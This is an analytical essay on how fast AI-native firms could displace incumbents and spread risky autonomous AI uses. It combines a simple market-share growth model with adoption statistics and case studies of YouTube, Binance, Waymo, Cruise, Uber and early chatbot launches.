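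Factories took decades to move from a few motors to full electrification, while some of Anthropic's customers seem to have deepened their use of AI within a year. This is the best evidence that AI is spreading faster than the history of electricity would suggest. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though, from about 144 percent in one quarter to about 47 percent in the next.

Revenue is still an imperfect measure of adoption. It includes sales to individuals and to customers outside the United States, and it rises when customers choose more expensive models. A few customers that run agents for hours can also account for a large share of sales. Allen suggests that a few areas, such as software engineering, might use enough AI to justify the industry's investment. If so, revenue could grow twelvefold while AI use in hospitals and courts hardly changed.

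### Which uses are still rare

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of them used it in no more than three business functions. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52 percent, followed by strategy and business development, then IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Employees who used generative AI mostly used it to write or edit, look things up and analyse documents.

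A sensitive industry can therefore have high AI adoption without using AI much for its sensitive work. According to Kent Applied, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, slightly more than the 24.6 percent of all firms. Narayanan and Kapoor treat medicine as a field where caution slows AI down, and the figure is weak evidence against them because it includes child care and counts a doctor's surgery that uses AI only for its newsletter. At Duke's health system, by contrast, AI works directly on patient records, and only two tasks had passed the checks for release to everyone.

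The Census data also imply a rough upper limit of about 2 percent on the share of US firms that had replaced more than a few tasks with AI. Two thirds of the firms that use AI said they used it only to help people with tasks, and not to replace tasks or create new ones. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. The upper limit assumes that the entire remaining third of AI-using firms had replaced at least one task. Many of the replaced tasks are probably harmless, such as typing up meetings, so high-stakes autonomous use must have been rarer still at the beginning of 2026.

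That leaves more time for safety work on these uses than the general adoption figures suggest, unless the firms in that 2 percent are quickly winning customers from the rest.

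## How fast new firms displace old ones

Even if incumbents never let AI agents work unsupervised, the practice could become common because firms that allow it grow. How soon that happens depends on how much faster AI-native firms grow than incumbents.

### A simple model of market share

Suppose the sales of AI-native firms grow at a constant continuous rate, and those of incumbents grow at a lower one. Call the difference g. The ratio of the AI-native firms' share to the incumbents' share then changes as follows:

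ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(gt)

Here e is about 2.718. Growth in the market as a whole cancels out, because it raises both groups' sales.

When a group of firms has 1 percent of a market, the ratio of its share to the rest of the market is 1 to 99. At 5 percent the ratio is 1 to 19, which is 5.2 times as high. The natural logarithm of 5.2 is 1.65, so going from 1 to 5 percent takes 1.65/g years. Going from 1 to 50 percent requires the ratio to rise 99-fold, which takes 4.6/g years.

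| Growth gap (g) | Years from 1% to 5% | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

If incumbents grow by 5 percent a year, AI-native firms have to grow by 28 percent a year for a gap of 0.2 between the two continuously compounded growth rates, and by 185 percent a year for a gap of 1.

Suppose incumbents would take ten years to adopt a risky use of AI, while AI-native firms start with 1 percent of the market and all use it from the beginning. If the AI-native firms' continuous growth rate is higher than the incumbents' by 0.2 per year, they would have about 7 percent of the market after ten years, so adoption would still have been delayed across most of the market. If the difference is 1 per year, they would have half the market in under five years.

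If incumbents need only two years to adopt AI, AI-native firms reach no more than 7 percent of the market, even with a growth gap of 1. The share they gain depends on the growth gap multiplied by the delay, so competition from new firms undermines long delays much more than short ones. The slowest of the four NHS hospitals that finished the spinal-fracture project took 20 months, and a new competitor would have needed a gap of about 1 to grow from 1 to 5 percent of the market in that time. But if a friction would hold incumbents back for 20 years, a gap of 0.5 lets new firms take half the market in less than 10 years.

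New firms may cause serious harm with far less than half the market. In a country with 200 million medical appointments a year, a 5 percent share is 10 million appointments. If an AI agent made a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000, it would endanger 1,000 patients a year. New firms may also attract the people most likely to be harmed, such as borrowers whom other lenders have turned down. Some accidents also hurt people who have never dealt with the firm responsible, as when automated trading disrupts a whole market. For accidents like these, how soon the first careless firm opens matters more than how soon such firms reach 5 percent of the market.

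On the other hand, regulators can notice harm while the new firms' share is still small. That share takes 2.9/g years to grow from 5 to 50 percent, which is 15 years if the gap g is 0.2 and 3 years if it is 1. NHS England published three versions of its guidance on note-writing AI in 15 months, so even 3 years could be enough if a regulator notices the harm early and acts on it.

### Why the growth gap changes

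The model's least realistic assumption is that g stays constant. Small firms can grow very quickly because they start from almost nothing, but they usually slow down after winning the customers who were easiest to persuade. If the gap is 1 in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly gaps (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) never add up to more than 2, so the ratio can rise at most 7.4-fold. Firms that began with 1 percent of the market would never get past 7 percent, although extrapolating from their first year would give them half of it within five years. The sharp slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 shows how quickly such rates can change.

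Failures among new firms also reduce the gap. Suppose 20 out of every 100 new firms close each year and the survivors each grow by 50 percent. The group's sales then grow by only 20 percent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If incumbents grow by 5 percent, the gap is 0.13, and the new firms take twelve years to get from 1 to 5 percent of the market. Counting only the survivors' growth would give a gap of 0.36 and less than five years. News about successful start-ups therefore makes market selection look faster than it is.

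New firms that open later have the opposite effect. If they took an extra half a percent of the market from incumbents every year, a group with a gap of 0.2 would reach 5 percent in about four years instead of eight. AI seems to encourage people to start firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which covers all firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024, finds that generative AI led to more new firms, mainly small ones, especially in areas with many people skilled in AI. In the United States, venture capital investors are backing more companies with smaller sums, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026). But a registered firm may never win a customer, and smaller investments might leave each start-up less able to challenge a large incumbent.

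The model also assumes that incumbents don't adopt the risky use. If they do, they may stop losing customers, and the growth gap shrinks. But the risky use still spreads, so a smaller growth gap is not necessarily good for safety.

### How much faster young firms grow

*Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the growth of young and old publicly listed companies. It uses each company's age and size in a given year between 2003 and 2019, and its sales growth over the next five years. The estimates imply that a five-year-old company's sales grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than those of a 50-year-old company of similar size. With that gap, young firms would need 33 years to go from 1 to 5 percent of a market.

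The growth gap between younger and older firms was larger when new technology required people to work differently. For example, when car makers began to depend more on software, they needed software engineers, whose work rewards flexibility, whereas hardware engineers put more emphasis on preventing errors. To measure such changes, Crouzet and co-authors used patent texts to predict which occupations would grow or shrink in each industry, and combined these predictions with data on each occupation's working style. In industries where the predicted change in style was one standard deviation above average, the gap was about 0.06 instead of 0.05. These industries also attracted roughly a third more venture capital. The number of patents in an industry made no significant difference to the gap.

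They explain the pattern with a model in which a firm writes a rule each time it solves a new kind of problem. Older firms have met more problems and so have more rules. When a firm starts a new line of business, managers of the old one sometimes object to how the new one wants to solve a problem, and a committee has to go through the existing rules. The share of time that the new managers have left for production is:

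1 − γ × Δ

Here Δ is the chance of disagreement, which is higher when the two businesses work in different styles. γ is the time each dispute takes, which rises with the number of rules. Suppose the two sides disagree about 40 percent of problems. An old firm with a γ of 0.5 loses 20 percent of its new managers' time, while a younger firm with a γ of 0.1 loses 4 percent. Employee reviews fit this account, with those of older firms more often mentioning rules and too many meetings.

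The model treats all rules alike, though some are protective. A bank might require two people to approve a large payment because a single employee once stole from it. In the model, this rule helps the old business but slows a new one, even if both are equally exposed to theft. A new bank works faster partly because it hasn't yet had a theft that would lead it to adopt the rule. The study doesn't show how much of the growth gap comes from losing protective rules and how much from losing pointless meetings.

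A gap of 0.05 is a baseline for ordinary young companies, not a forecast for AI-native ones, most of which are younger and not listed. It is still much smaller than the gap new firms would need to transform an industry in a few years, and a change in working style adds only about a fifth to it. For AI-native firms to take half of a market within five years, AI would have to favour new firms far more than the technologies of 2003 to 2019 did.

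Old firms have also been good at commercialising inventions. Crouzet and colleagues used a language model to classify 10,876 twentieth-century inventions by whether the company that was most successful at first selling each one was less than ten years old. Older companies led for a share of inventions roughly in line with their share of employment, which is around 80 percent. DuPont was more than 100 years old when it introduced nylon, and established drug companies were the most successful sellers of antibiotics, while new companies led in cars, aircraft and semiconductors. The language model may have misclassified some cases, but the results give little reason to assume that an important invention needs new firms to bring it to market.

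### American shops in the 1990s

Strong market selection can produce nearly all of an industry's productivity growth, as it did in US retail in the 1990s. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) followed individual shops through that decade, when retailers were adopting new technology and many shops opened and closed. Virtually all the growth in output per worker came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed.

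Average productivity can rise when new firms replace weaker ones, even if no surviving firm improves. Suppose 80 shops each sell $110 of goods per hour of work and 20 sell $60, so the average is $100 if all work the same hours. If the 20 weaker shops close and 20 new ones open that sell $120 an hour, the average rises to $112, a gain of 12 percent.

This is what Crampton expected of firms that are slow to use AI, except that the study counts each shop separately. A large part of the gain came from national chains opening productive new branches while single-shop businesses closed. Each new branch counts as a new shop, but it belongs to an existing firm and normally opens with that firm's suppliers, managers and procedures, including any safety procedures. Similarly, an established bank could open an AI-run lending branch that takes customers from small lenders, which would bring more business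 under an incumbent's controls.

The result is about productivity, so it can't be used to calculate a growth gap. New shops can account for all of an industry's productivity growth over a decade, whether they take a fifth of its sales in that time, as in the example, or most of them.

### How often incumbents lose

In the best-known test of Christensen's theory of disruption, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took 77 cases from two of his books. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each about what had happened. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation.

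Incumbents floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, or 62 percent. Christensen and his co-author chose these cases to illustrate disruption, so incumbents in general probably do better. Some new products helped incumbents, as credit scoring supported lenders' existing business. Other new products coexisted with the old ones, as catalogue sales did with department stores.

The theory's explanation did worse than its prediction. King and Baatartogtokh looked for four elements: incumbents kept improving their products, the improvements went beyond what customers needed, the incumbents could have responded to the new rivals but failed to, and they then floundered. Only seven cases had all four. In 60 cases, the experts did not think that products had exceeded customers' needs. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) points out that this is a very literal reading of the theory, because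 an incumbent that lost its whole market counts against the theory if its products had never exceeded customers' needs. For AI safety, whether incumbents are displaced matters more than whether the theory explains why.

The experts thought that incumbents in 30 cases could not have responded. Some, such as timber companies facing competition from plastics, lacked the skills. Rules stopped others. US airlines could not compete freely on price until 1978, and law schools still risk their accreditation if they teach too many hours online. These incumbents cannot close the growth gap by imitating new firms, so assuming a constant gap is more realistic for them than for most. A hospital might be in a similar position if the law required a doctor to approve its agent's prescriptions but not those of an online service.

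Even experts on disruption have found it hard to predict. In 2003 Christensen and his co-author expected ultrasound to displace other medical imaging, but better X-ray and magnetic resonance machines have largely confined it to specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen and Bower had earlier warned makers of 2.5-inch disk drives that 1.8-inch drives threatened them, but the 1.8-inch drives have since gone out of production. In both cases, the older technology improved faster than expected. An incumbent's existing software may do the same, especially since its supplier can add the same AI models that the start-ups use.

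The test also doesn't measure how long incumbents took to flounder, only how many did. This matters because regulators have far more time if an incumbent declines over 40 years than if it collapses in four.

### When slow-changing firms have the advantage

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that competition can favour organisations that change slowly, whereas most arguments about competition assume that it rewards quick change. Customers, investors and regulators want organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires fixed routines and clear responsibilities, which make an organisation hard to change. Selection therefore tends to favour organisations with "structural inertia", their term for changing slowly compared with one's surroundings.

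Their argument also explains why change itself can be dangerous. New organisations fail more often than old ones because their staff have not yet learned their roles and outsiders do not yet trust them. An old firm that reorganises its core work loses some of its routines and for a while faces risks similar to a new firm's. If a hospital rebuilt its wards around AI agents, for example, nurses might lose the habits that helped them catch one another's mistakes before they had developed new habits to replace them.

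If this is right, some protective controls help a firm survive. An audit trail lets a lender show a court why it refused a loan, and a written procedure lets a hospital follow the same steps at night as during the day. Buyers who value such evidence may avoid an AI-native firm that cannot provide it, as banks do when they reject suppliers that lack it. But inertia also preserves bad routines, such as slow purchasing and reviews that nobody reads carefully.

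How far the argument applies to AI depends on how quickly conditions change. Slow-changing firms do well if the methods that made them reliable still work. If AI cuts the cost of a service by 90 percent within two years, a reliable firm with the old costs may fail before its reliability can help it. How far it applies also depends on whether customers can recognise reliability, which is easier for a hospital buying software than for a patient choosing an online clinic.

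### What AI-native start-ups look like

Studies of AI-native firms have so far measured how these firms are organised better than how much business they take from older firms. The main sample in *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) was start-ups that went through Y Combinator, a US programme that invests in and trains new companies, between 2020 and 2024. Of the 2,891 start-ups, 990 described themselves as AI companies, according to Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*.

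These start-ups were 25 percent smaller than others in the same industry and year group but had comparable valuations. They had a higher share of engineers and lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, and their hierarchies were half a level shallower. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI start-up had about 13 workers and the average non-AI one 42, but most of that difference disappears within the same industry and year group. In a larger sample of US start-ups with venture capital, the AI firms were only 12 percent smaller.

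Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI to help a firm's own staff and building it into the product the firm sells. Only building it into the product was associated with smaller teams. The difference was largest in services such as health care and media, where AI-native firms had about 30 percent as many workers as comparable start-ups. Gamma, which sells AI software for making presentations, serves millions of users with about 30 employees, according to Buteau. A traditional design agency would need designers to work on every order, even if they used AI to work faster.

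An AI-native clinic would not have to recruit and train a doctor for every few thousand new patients, though it would have to pay for more computing. This is the strongest reason to expect a larger growth gap than Crouzet and colleagues measured. If the product depends on software doing most of the work without staff, an incumbent cannot catch up just by giving its employees a chatbot. It would have to change how it delivers the service, and its accumulated rules slow that kind of change most.

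Companies with comparable valuations can have very different market shares. A valuation is what investors think a company is worth, and for a young start-up it depends mostly on the profits they hope it will earn later. If two start-ups are each worth $100 million and one has 30 employees while the other has 40, the smaller one has a third more value per employee, but both might have only a few customers. Start-ups can also call themselves AI companies to attract investors, and valuations may fall if enthusiasm for AI does.

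The comparison is also with other start-ups, not incumbents, so it does not provide the kind of growth gap required for the model. If anything, comparable valuations are mild evidence against very rapid displacement. Investors would presumably pay much more for AI-native start-ups if they expected these firms to take over their industries much sooner than other start-ups. However, investors could expect rapid growth but low profits if many AI-native firms use the same models and compete on price.

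Kim and Koning did not measure safety controls either. They recorded each team's size, jobs, seniority and levels of hierarchy. A firm with fewer managers may have fewer people to review an agent's work, or just fewer people to organise meetings. A firm of 13 with one compliance officer has proportionally more compliance staff than a firm of 42 with two. To learn whether AI-native firms have weaker controls, researchers would need to know which actions their agents can take without approval, how often staff test the agents and what happens after an error.

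### An experiment on start-ups

A field experiment provides better evidence that using AI makes firms grow. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave some of 515 fast-growing start-ups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, then compared them with the rest. The informed start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5 percent lower, and their demand for labour did not change.

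If the difference in revenue built up over one year and the same advantage continued, the growth gap would be 0.64 a year. A group of firms with 1 percent of a market would then reach 5 percent in about two and a half years and 50 percent in about seven. This calculation is generous to the new firms, because a start-up can double its revenue much more easily when it has few customers than when it has thousands, and because the experiment compared start-ups with one another, not with incumbents.

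The gains behind this average were also uneven, with the largest revenue gains among the top tenth of firms. Suppose 90 of 100 start-ups earn $100,000 each and the other ten earn $1 million each. If the top ten raised their revenue to $2.7 million each and the others gained nothing, total revenue would still rise 1.9-fold. The result still matters because a few very successful firms can be enough to displace incumbents, but safety may then depend heavily on those few firms' controls.

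The experiment also suggests that AI-native firms face adoption frictions. These start-ups were new and could use the same AI tools, but many had not worked out where to use them. Not knowing where AI is useful is an incidental friction, and the researchers reduced it with little more than examples. Incumbents can learn from examples too, which would make some of the start-ups' advantage temporary. But The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* quotes Kim and Koning's warning that "differential adoption rates may translate into widening performance gaps", because firms that use AI may also learn faster. Following the same start-ups and a group of incumbents for several more years would show whether the gap widens or closes.

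### Incumbents that copy or buy their rivals

Some incumbents are already trying to become smaller and faster. Block, the payments company behind Cash App, is cutting its workforce from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, according to HRD's list of companies that have cut jobs while adopting AI. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". Salesforce, which sells business software, cut 4,000 customer-support jobs, and its chief executive also gave AI as the reason.

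Job cuts are imperfect evidence of imitation, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. If the cuts do reflect AI taking over work, large firms are changing within a year or two, much sooner than faster-growing rivals would displace them at any growth gap measured so far. Imitation can also extend to the staff who manage risk. TD Bank cut 2 percent of its staff across several areas, including risk management, as it tried to become "simpler and faster" while investing in AI. The bank may not have dropped any checks, because software might now do the same work or the lost jobs might have been clerical.

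Imitation by incumbents can spread a risky use faster than market selection because incumbents are so much larger. Suppose AI-native firms have 5 percent of a market and use agents for everything, while incumbents use them for 2 percent of their work. If incumbents raised that to 7 percent, they would add as much agent work as the AI-native firms would by nearly doubling their market share. With a growth gap of 0.2, the AI-native firms would need almost four years to do that.

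Incumbents can also buy their rivals. An acquisition can reduce an AI-native firm's independent market share to zero without changing how its customers are served, so anyone tracking only independent firms would wrongly conclude that the threat had passed. The effect on safety depends on what happens to the firm's agents afterwards. A bank that buys an AI-native lender could require its risk committee to review the lender's agents, which would extend the bank's controls to the lender's customers. It could also leave the lender alone to preserve its speed and then move its own borrowers there, which would take them outside those controls.

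## Whether weaker controls help a firm win

When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it faced the same choice as a bank that buys an AI-native lender. It could extend its own checks to the company it was buying or drop them. Google's own video website had checked every upload before anyone could watch it, and YouTube had not. Google dropped the copyright checks on its own site five weeks before announcing the purchase and left YouTube's policy unchanged.

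YouTube is a well-known example of a firm that seems to have won partly because it lacked a protective control. Such cases test the claim that controls hurt a firm more than they help it. Growth figures for new firms are not enough to test this, because new firms differ from incumbents in many other ways. A useful case has to identify the missing control and show whether its absence made the firm grow faster. It also matters who was harmed, how soon anyone traced the harm to the firm, and what happened to the firm and the practice afterwards.

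### YouTube and Google Video

YouTube opened to the public in April 2005. It published videos immediately and usually removed infringing ones only when the copyright owner complained. Until September 2006, Google Video had an employee check each upload for copyright infringement, pornography and violence before it appeared.

Most of the evidence about the two sites comes from the media company Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube and Google over 62,637 clips of its films and programmes. Viacom's statement of facts (Viacom, 2010) draws on the two companies' internal emails. It is one side's account, and Techdirt's *Analysis Of Google And Viacom's Arguments Over YouTube* warned that the filings quote only fragments of emails, which may mislead out of context.

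Google's reviewers rejected about 10 percent of uploads, around nine in ten of those for copyright. A check that removes less than a tenth of a site's videos could remove most of its views if the removed videos are much more popular than the rest. Google found in May 2007 that the average YouTube video had 110 views, while those removed for copyright infringement had averaged 765. If 9 of every 100 videos on a site infringed copyright and averaged 765 views, and all 100 averaged 110, those nine would have 6,885 of the 11,000 views, or 63 percent.

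The real effect may have been smaller, because copyright owners are most likely to notice popular clips. But Credit Suisse, which valued YouTube for Google, made a similar estimate. It put professionally made material at 60 percent of views and assumed that only a tenth of those views would be of authorised clips in 2007, leaving 54 percent of all views unauthorised.

Google's managers believed that the missing control helped YouTube. By May 2006 YouTube had far more users than Google Video, and a draft Google presentation listed YouTube's "liberal copyright policy" as one reason. Google executive Peter Chane had written in January that YouTube had an advantage because "they aren't the target that we are". Google had $11.2 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2006, so it had much more to lose from a lawsuit than a start-up.

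Google's managers argued about whether to copy YouTube by relaxing copyright screening. According to a message from the executive in charge of content deals, Google's chief executive favoured the change and its co-founder Sergey Brin opposed it. A product manager listed ten reasons to keep screening, including that pirated videos would make it harder to sign deals with studios. Google stopped screening for copyright around 1 September 2006.

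If screening had been holding Google Video back, its audience should have begun to catch up once the screening stopped. But Google announced that it was buying YouTube 38 days later, which was too soon to tell whether it would.

YouTube may also have won for other reasons. Google's staff proposed to beat it by improving "features and user experience", so they evidently saw room to improve Google Video. YouTube said in court that its founders had built the site for sharing personal videos, but Viacom disputed this. Whatever attracted the first users, people who want an audience upload to the site that already has one. Lax controls probably helped YouTube grow quickly, but nobody knows how large it would have become if it had screened uploads.

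Copyright owners bore the harm and had little trouble tracing it, since they could search YouTube for the names of their programmes, although this did not find videos that users had marked as private. The law limited what they could do about it. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from liability for what users upload if the websites meet certain conditions, such as removing material when its owner complains. In Viacom's lawsuit, the trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010 and again in 2013, after an appeals court had revived the case. Viacom settled in 2014.

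Google had paid YouTube's owners long before then. It set aside 12.5 percent of the $1.65 billion purchase price, about $206 million, to cover legal claims. Sequoia Capital, YouTube's largest venture investor, had put in about $9 million and received Google shares worth $516 million.

Chane had expected Google to impose its "zero tolerance policy" on YouTube and thought this would greatly reduce the site's traffic. According to Viacom, Google adopted YouTube's laxer policy instead. In October 2007, YouTube introduced Content ID, software that compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners and lets the owners block a match or earn money from it. YouTube had already won by the time it brought back this control, which had been slow when people did it but which software could now do quickly.

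### Binance and the exchanges that checked customers

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened in 2017 without several controls that US law requires of financial firms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, people could for years open an account and trade after giving only an email address. Binance did not systematically monitor transactions and never filed a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. It also did not prevent Americans from trading with people in countries under US sanctions, and the resulting trades with users in Iran came to more than $898 million.

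Chief executives rarely say whether breaking a rule helped their company grow, but Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, did. He wrote in a 2019 chat that the company would not be as big if it had blocked American users "from day 1", according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*. Zhao was writing about access to the US market rather than identity checks, but he also admitted knowing that identity checks would lead some customers to go elsewhere.

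Much of the harm fell on people who had never used Binance, such as victims of ransomware and online scams whose money passed through it. Binance's staff saw the problem early. In February 2019, one compliance employee joked that the exchange needed a banner inviting people to launder drug money. Outsiders had much less information, partly because Binance failed to file reports that help the authorities learn of suspicious transactions. Binance also hid its American users. An internal report in 2020 listed 16 percent of registered users as being in the United States, more than in any other country, and the next month's report relabelled them "UNKWN".

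Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023, six years after it opened. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent compliance monitor for three years. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Breaking the law could have been profitable on average for Binance, even though the $4.3 billion it paid was 2.7 times the $1.6 billion of profit it had made from American users. In 2017 Binance could not know that it would have to pay anything. If it expected to gain $1.6 billion, and to lose $4.3 billion if the authorities acted, breaking the law was profitable on average as long as the chance of their acting was below 37 percent. The gain was probably larger than $1.6 billion, because Binance's biggest American customers also helped to attract customers in other countries, whose fees are not included in that figure.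 Traders prefer an exchange where they can quickly find someone to trade with, and those American customers did much of the trading.

Binance kept its lead after it added controls. It began to require identity documents from all users in August 2021 and stopped letting existing users trade without them in May 2022. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 42.7 percent of direct trading in cryptocurrencies on the ten largest centralised exchanges, up from 38.7 percent in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Binance's Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026). Total trading on those exchanges fell from $1.93 trillion to $1.65 trillion, so Binance's volume fell by about 6 percent while its rivals' fell by about 20 percent. Identity checks may do little harm to an exchange once it is large. They probably do more harm at the start, when each trader who goes elsewhere also makes the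 exchange less attractive to others.

Customers reacted much faster when their own money seemed to be at risk. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. International Business Times UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reported net withdrawals of $4.72 billion by 2 November. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026) reported that Binance's share of trading fell from about 48 to 42 percent. Those figures come from the research firm Kaiko, which uses a different measure from the one above. Some of the fall must be due to Binance temporarily suspending its services, and deposits exceeded withdrawals again within a week.

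The customers who left did not particularly favour more cautious exchanges. Coinbase, an American exchange, was checking its customers' identities long before Binance did, although New York fined it in 2023 for weak compliance. Its share rose from 9 to 9.6 percent. OKX's share rose from 11 to 14 percent, though its operator had pleaded guilty in 2025 to breaking US money-transmission law.

It is also unclear how far Binance has changed. In December 2026 The New York Times reported that a former executive had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected drug trafficking. Binance's internal investigation did not establish his motives, and the Times found no evidence of criminal charges, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026). Whale Alert's *NYT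 alleges Binance processed illicit transactions after U.S. settlement* (2026) reports that Binance denies suppressing compliance concerns. Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance* reports that a group of senators has asked the Treasury and the Justice Department how they are overseeing the company.

### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that careless firms lose. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares four companies. Alphabet's Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Uber's self-driving unit had a "notoriously lax safety culture". Tesla has also been aggressive, and critics often accuse it of testing unfinished software on its customers. When they wrote in 2025, Waymo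 led the industry, Uber had sold its unit and Cruise was about to close. They think safety caused much of this difference.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each car from two to one, and that person was looking at a phone. Removing the second person let Uber test twice as many cars with the same staff, so dropping this control probably sped up its work.

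Cruise's haste also helped it for a while. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, more than a year before Waymo did. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The state's regulator said the company had not at first disclosed the dragging, so the case concerned its honesty as well as its software. Cruise soon halted driverless rides nationwide.

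Safety convincingly explains Cruise's initial setback, since the suspension came within weeks and removed the company's main product. It explains the closure less completely. General Motors kept Cruise going for another 14 months, and when it stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, it cited the time and money still needed and the growing competition. But the suspension had made these problems worse, because Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road.

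Uber's case is less clear. The company, which had built its ride-hailing business by sidestepping taxi rules, resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash and sold its self-driving unit two years later. A month before the crash, it had settled a lawsuit in which Waymo accused it of using stolen trade secrets, and in 2020 it lost much of its income from rides because of the pandemic. Uber might have sold the unit, which was expensive to run, even if nobody had died.

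Narayanan and Kapoor leave out a useful comparison, Argo AI. This self-driving company, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in October 2022 because its owners stopped paying for it. A good safety record evidently does not save a company that runs out of money. Money may explain both Waymo's caution and its success, since Google started the project in 2009 and Alphabet could afford to wait years for revenue. A company with two years of funding left has more reason to hurry and is more likely to fail.

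The four companies therefore show that a firm can lose its market because of one serious safety failure, at least where a regulator can take its cars off the road, but not that caution alone makes a firm win.

Waymo's more recent record supports the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, that it is a safe operator. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, and it compares the company's cars with human drivers, not with more aggressive rivals.

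The regulator has restricted Waymo despite its good record. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The ban was narrower than California's action against Cruise, which had lost its entire driverless service in the state. By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and one of the faults had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

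Tesla fits the pattern least well. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which a driver had been using Autopilot, but assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver. If a Waymo car crashes with nobody at the wheel, the company has no driver to share the blame with. Selling driver assistance therefore protects Tesla somewhat from the consequences of errors in its software, even when investigators know exactly what happened.

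### Tracing harm on the road and on social media

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect carelessness to hurt firms in every industry as it did in self-driving. They say social media companies have faced lighter consequences partly because harm is harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a vehicle, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do.

The disagreement lasts because an effect can harm many people and still be hard to detect. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers become depressed in a given year, and that a new algorithm raises this to 10.5 percent. Among 1,000 users, there would be about 105 cases instead of 100. Chance alone often moves such a total by nine or ten either way, so nobody could detect the change by studying those 1,000 teenagers, and no doctor could say which five patients the algorithm had affected. Across 20 million users, it would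 have harmed 100,000 people. A study would have to be very large to find the effect, and would then have to rule out everything else that had changed in teenagers' lives.

The other reason is that people have had more than a century to work out what they expect of transport companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the car, nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. So the quick response to Cruise depended on institutions that took generations to build, and a new use of AI may not have equivalent institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they want governments to collect early evidence about the second kind.

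### Chatbots released early and late

Google demonstrated a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had not offered it to the public as a general chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One reason was that such systems state falsehoods confidently. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, CNBC reported. Chane had made much the same point about YouTube sixteen years earlier. Google may also have hesitated because a chatbot could take users away from its search advertising, which would be an incidental friction and not a protective control.

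Waiting clearly hurt Google. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, and OpenAI became the company that most people associated with chatbots. But Google was also hurt by hurrying. When it announced its rival, Bard, in February 2023, a promotional example contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors were probably reacting to the overall state of the race as well as the error.

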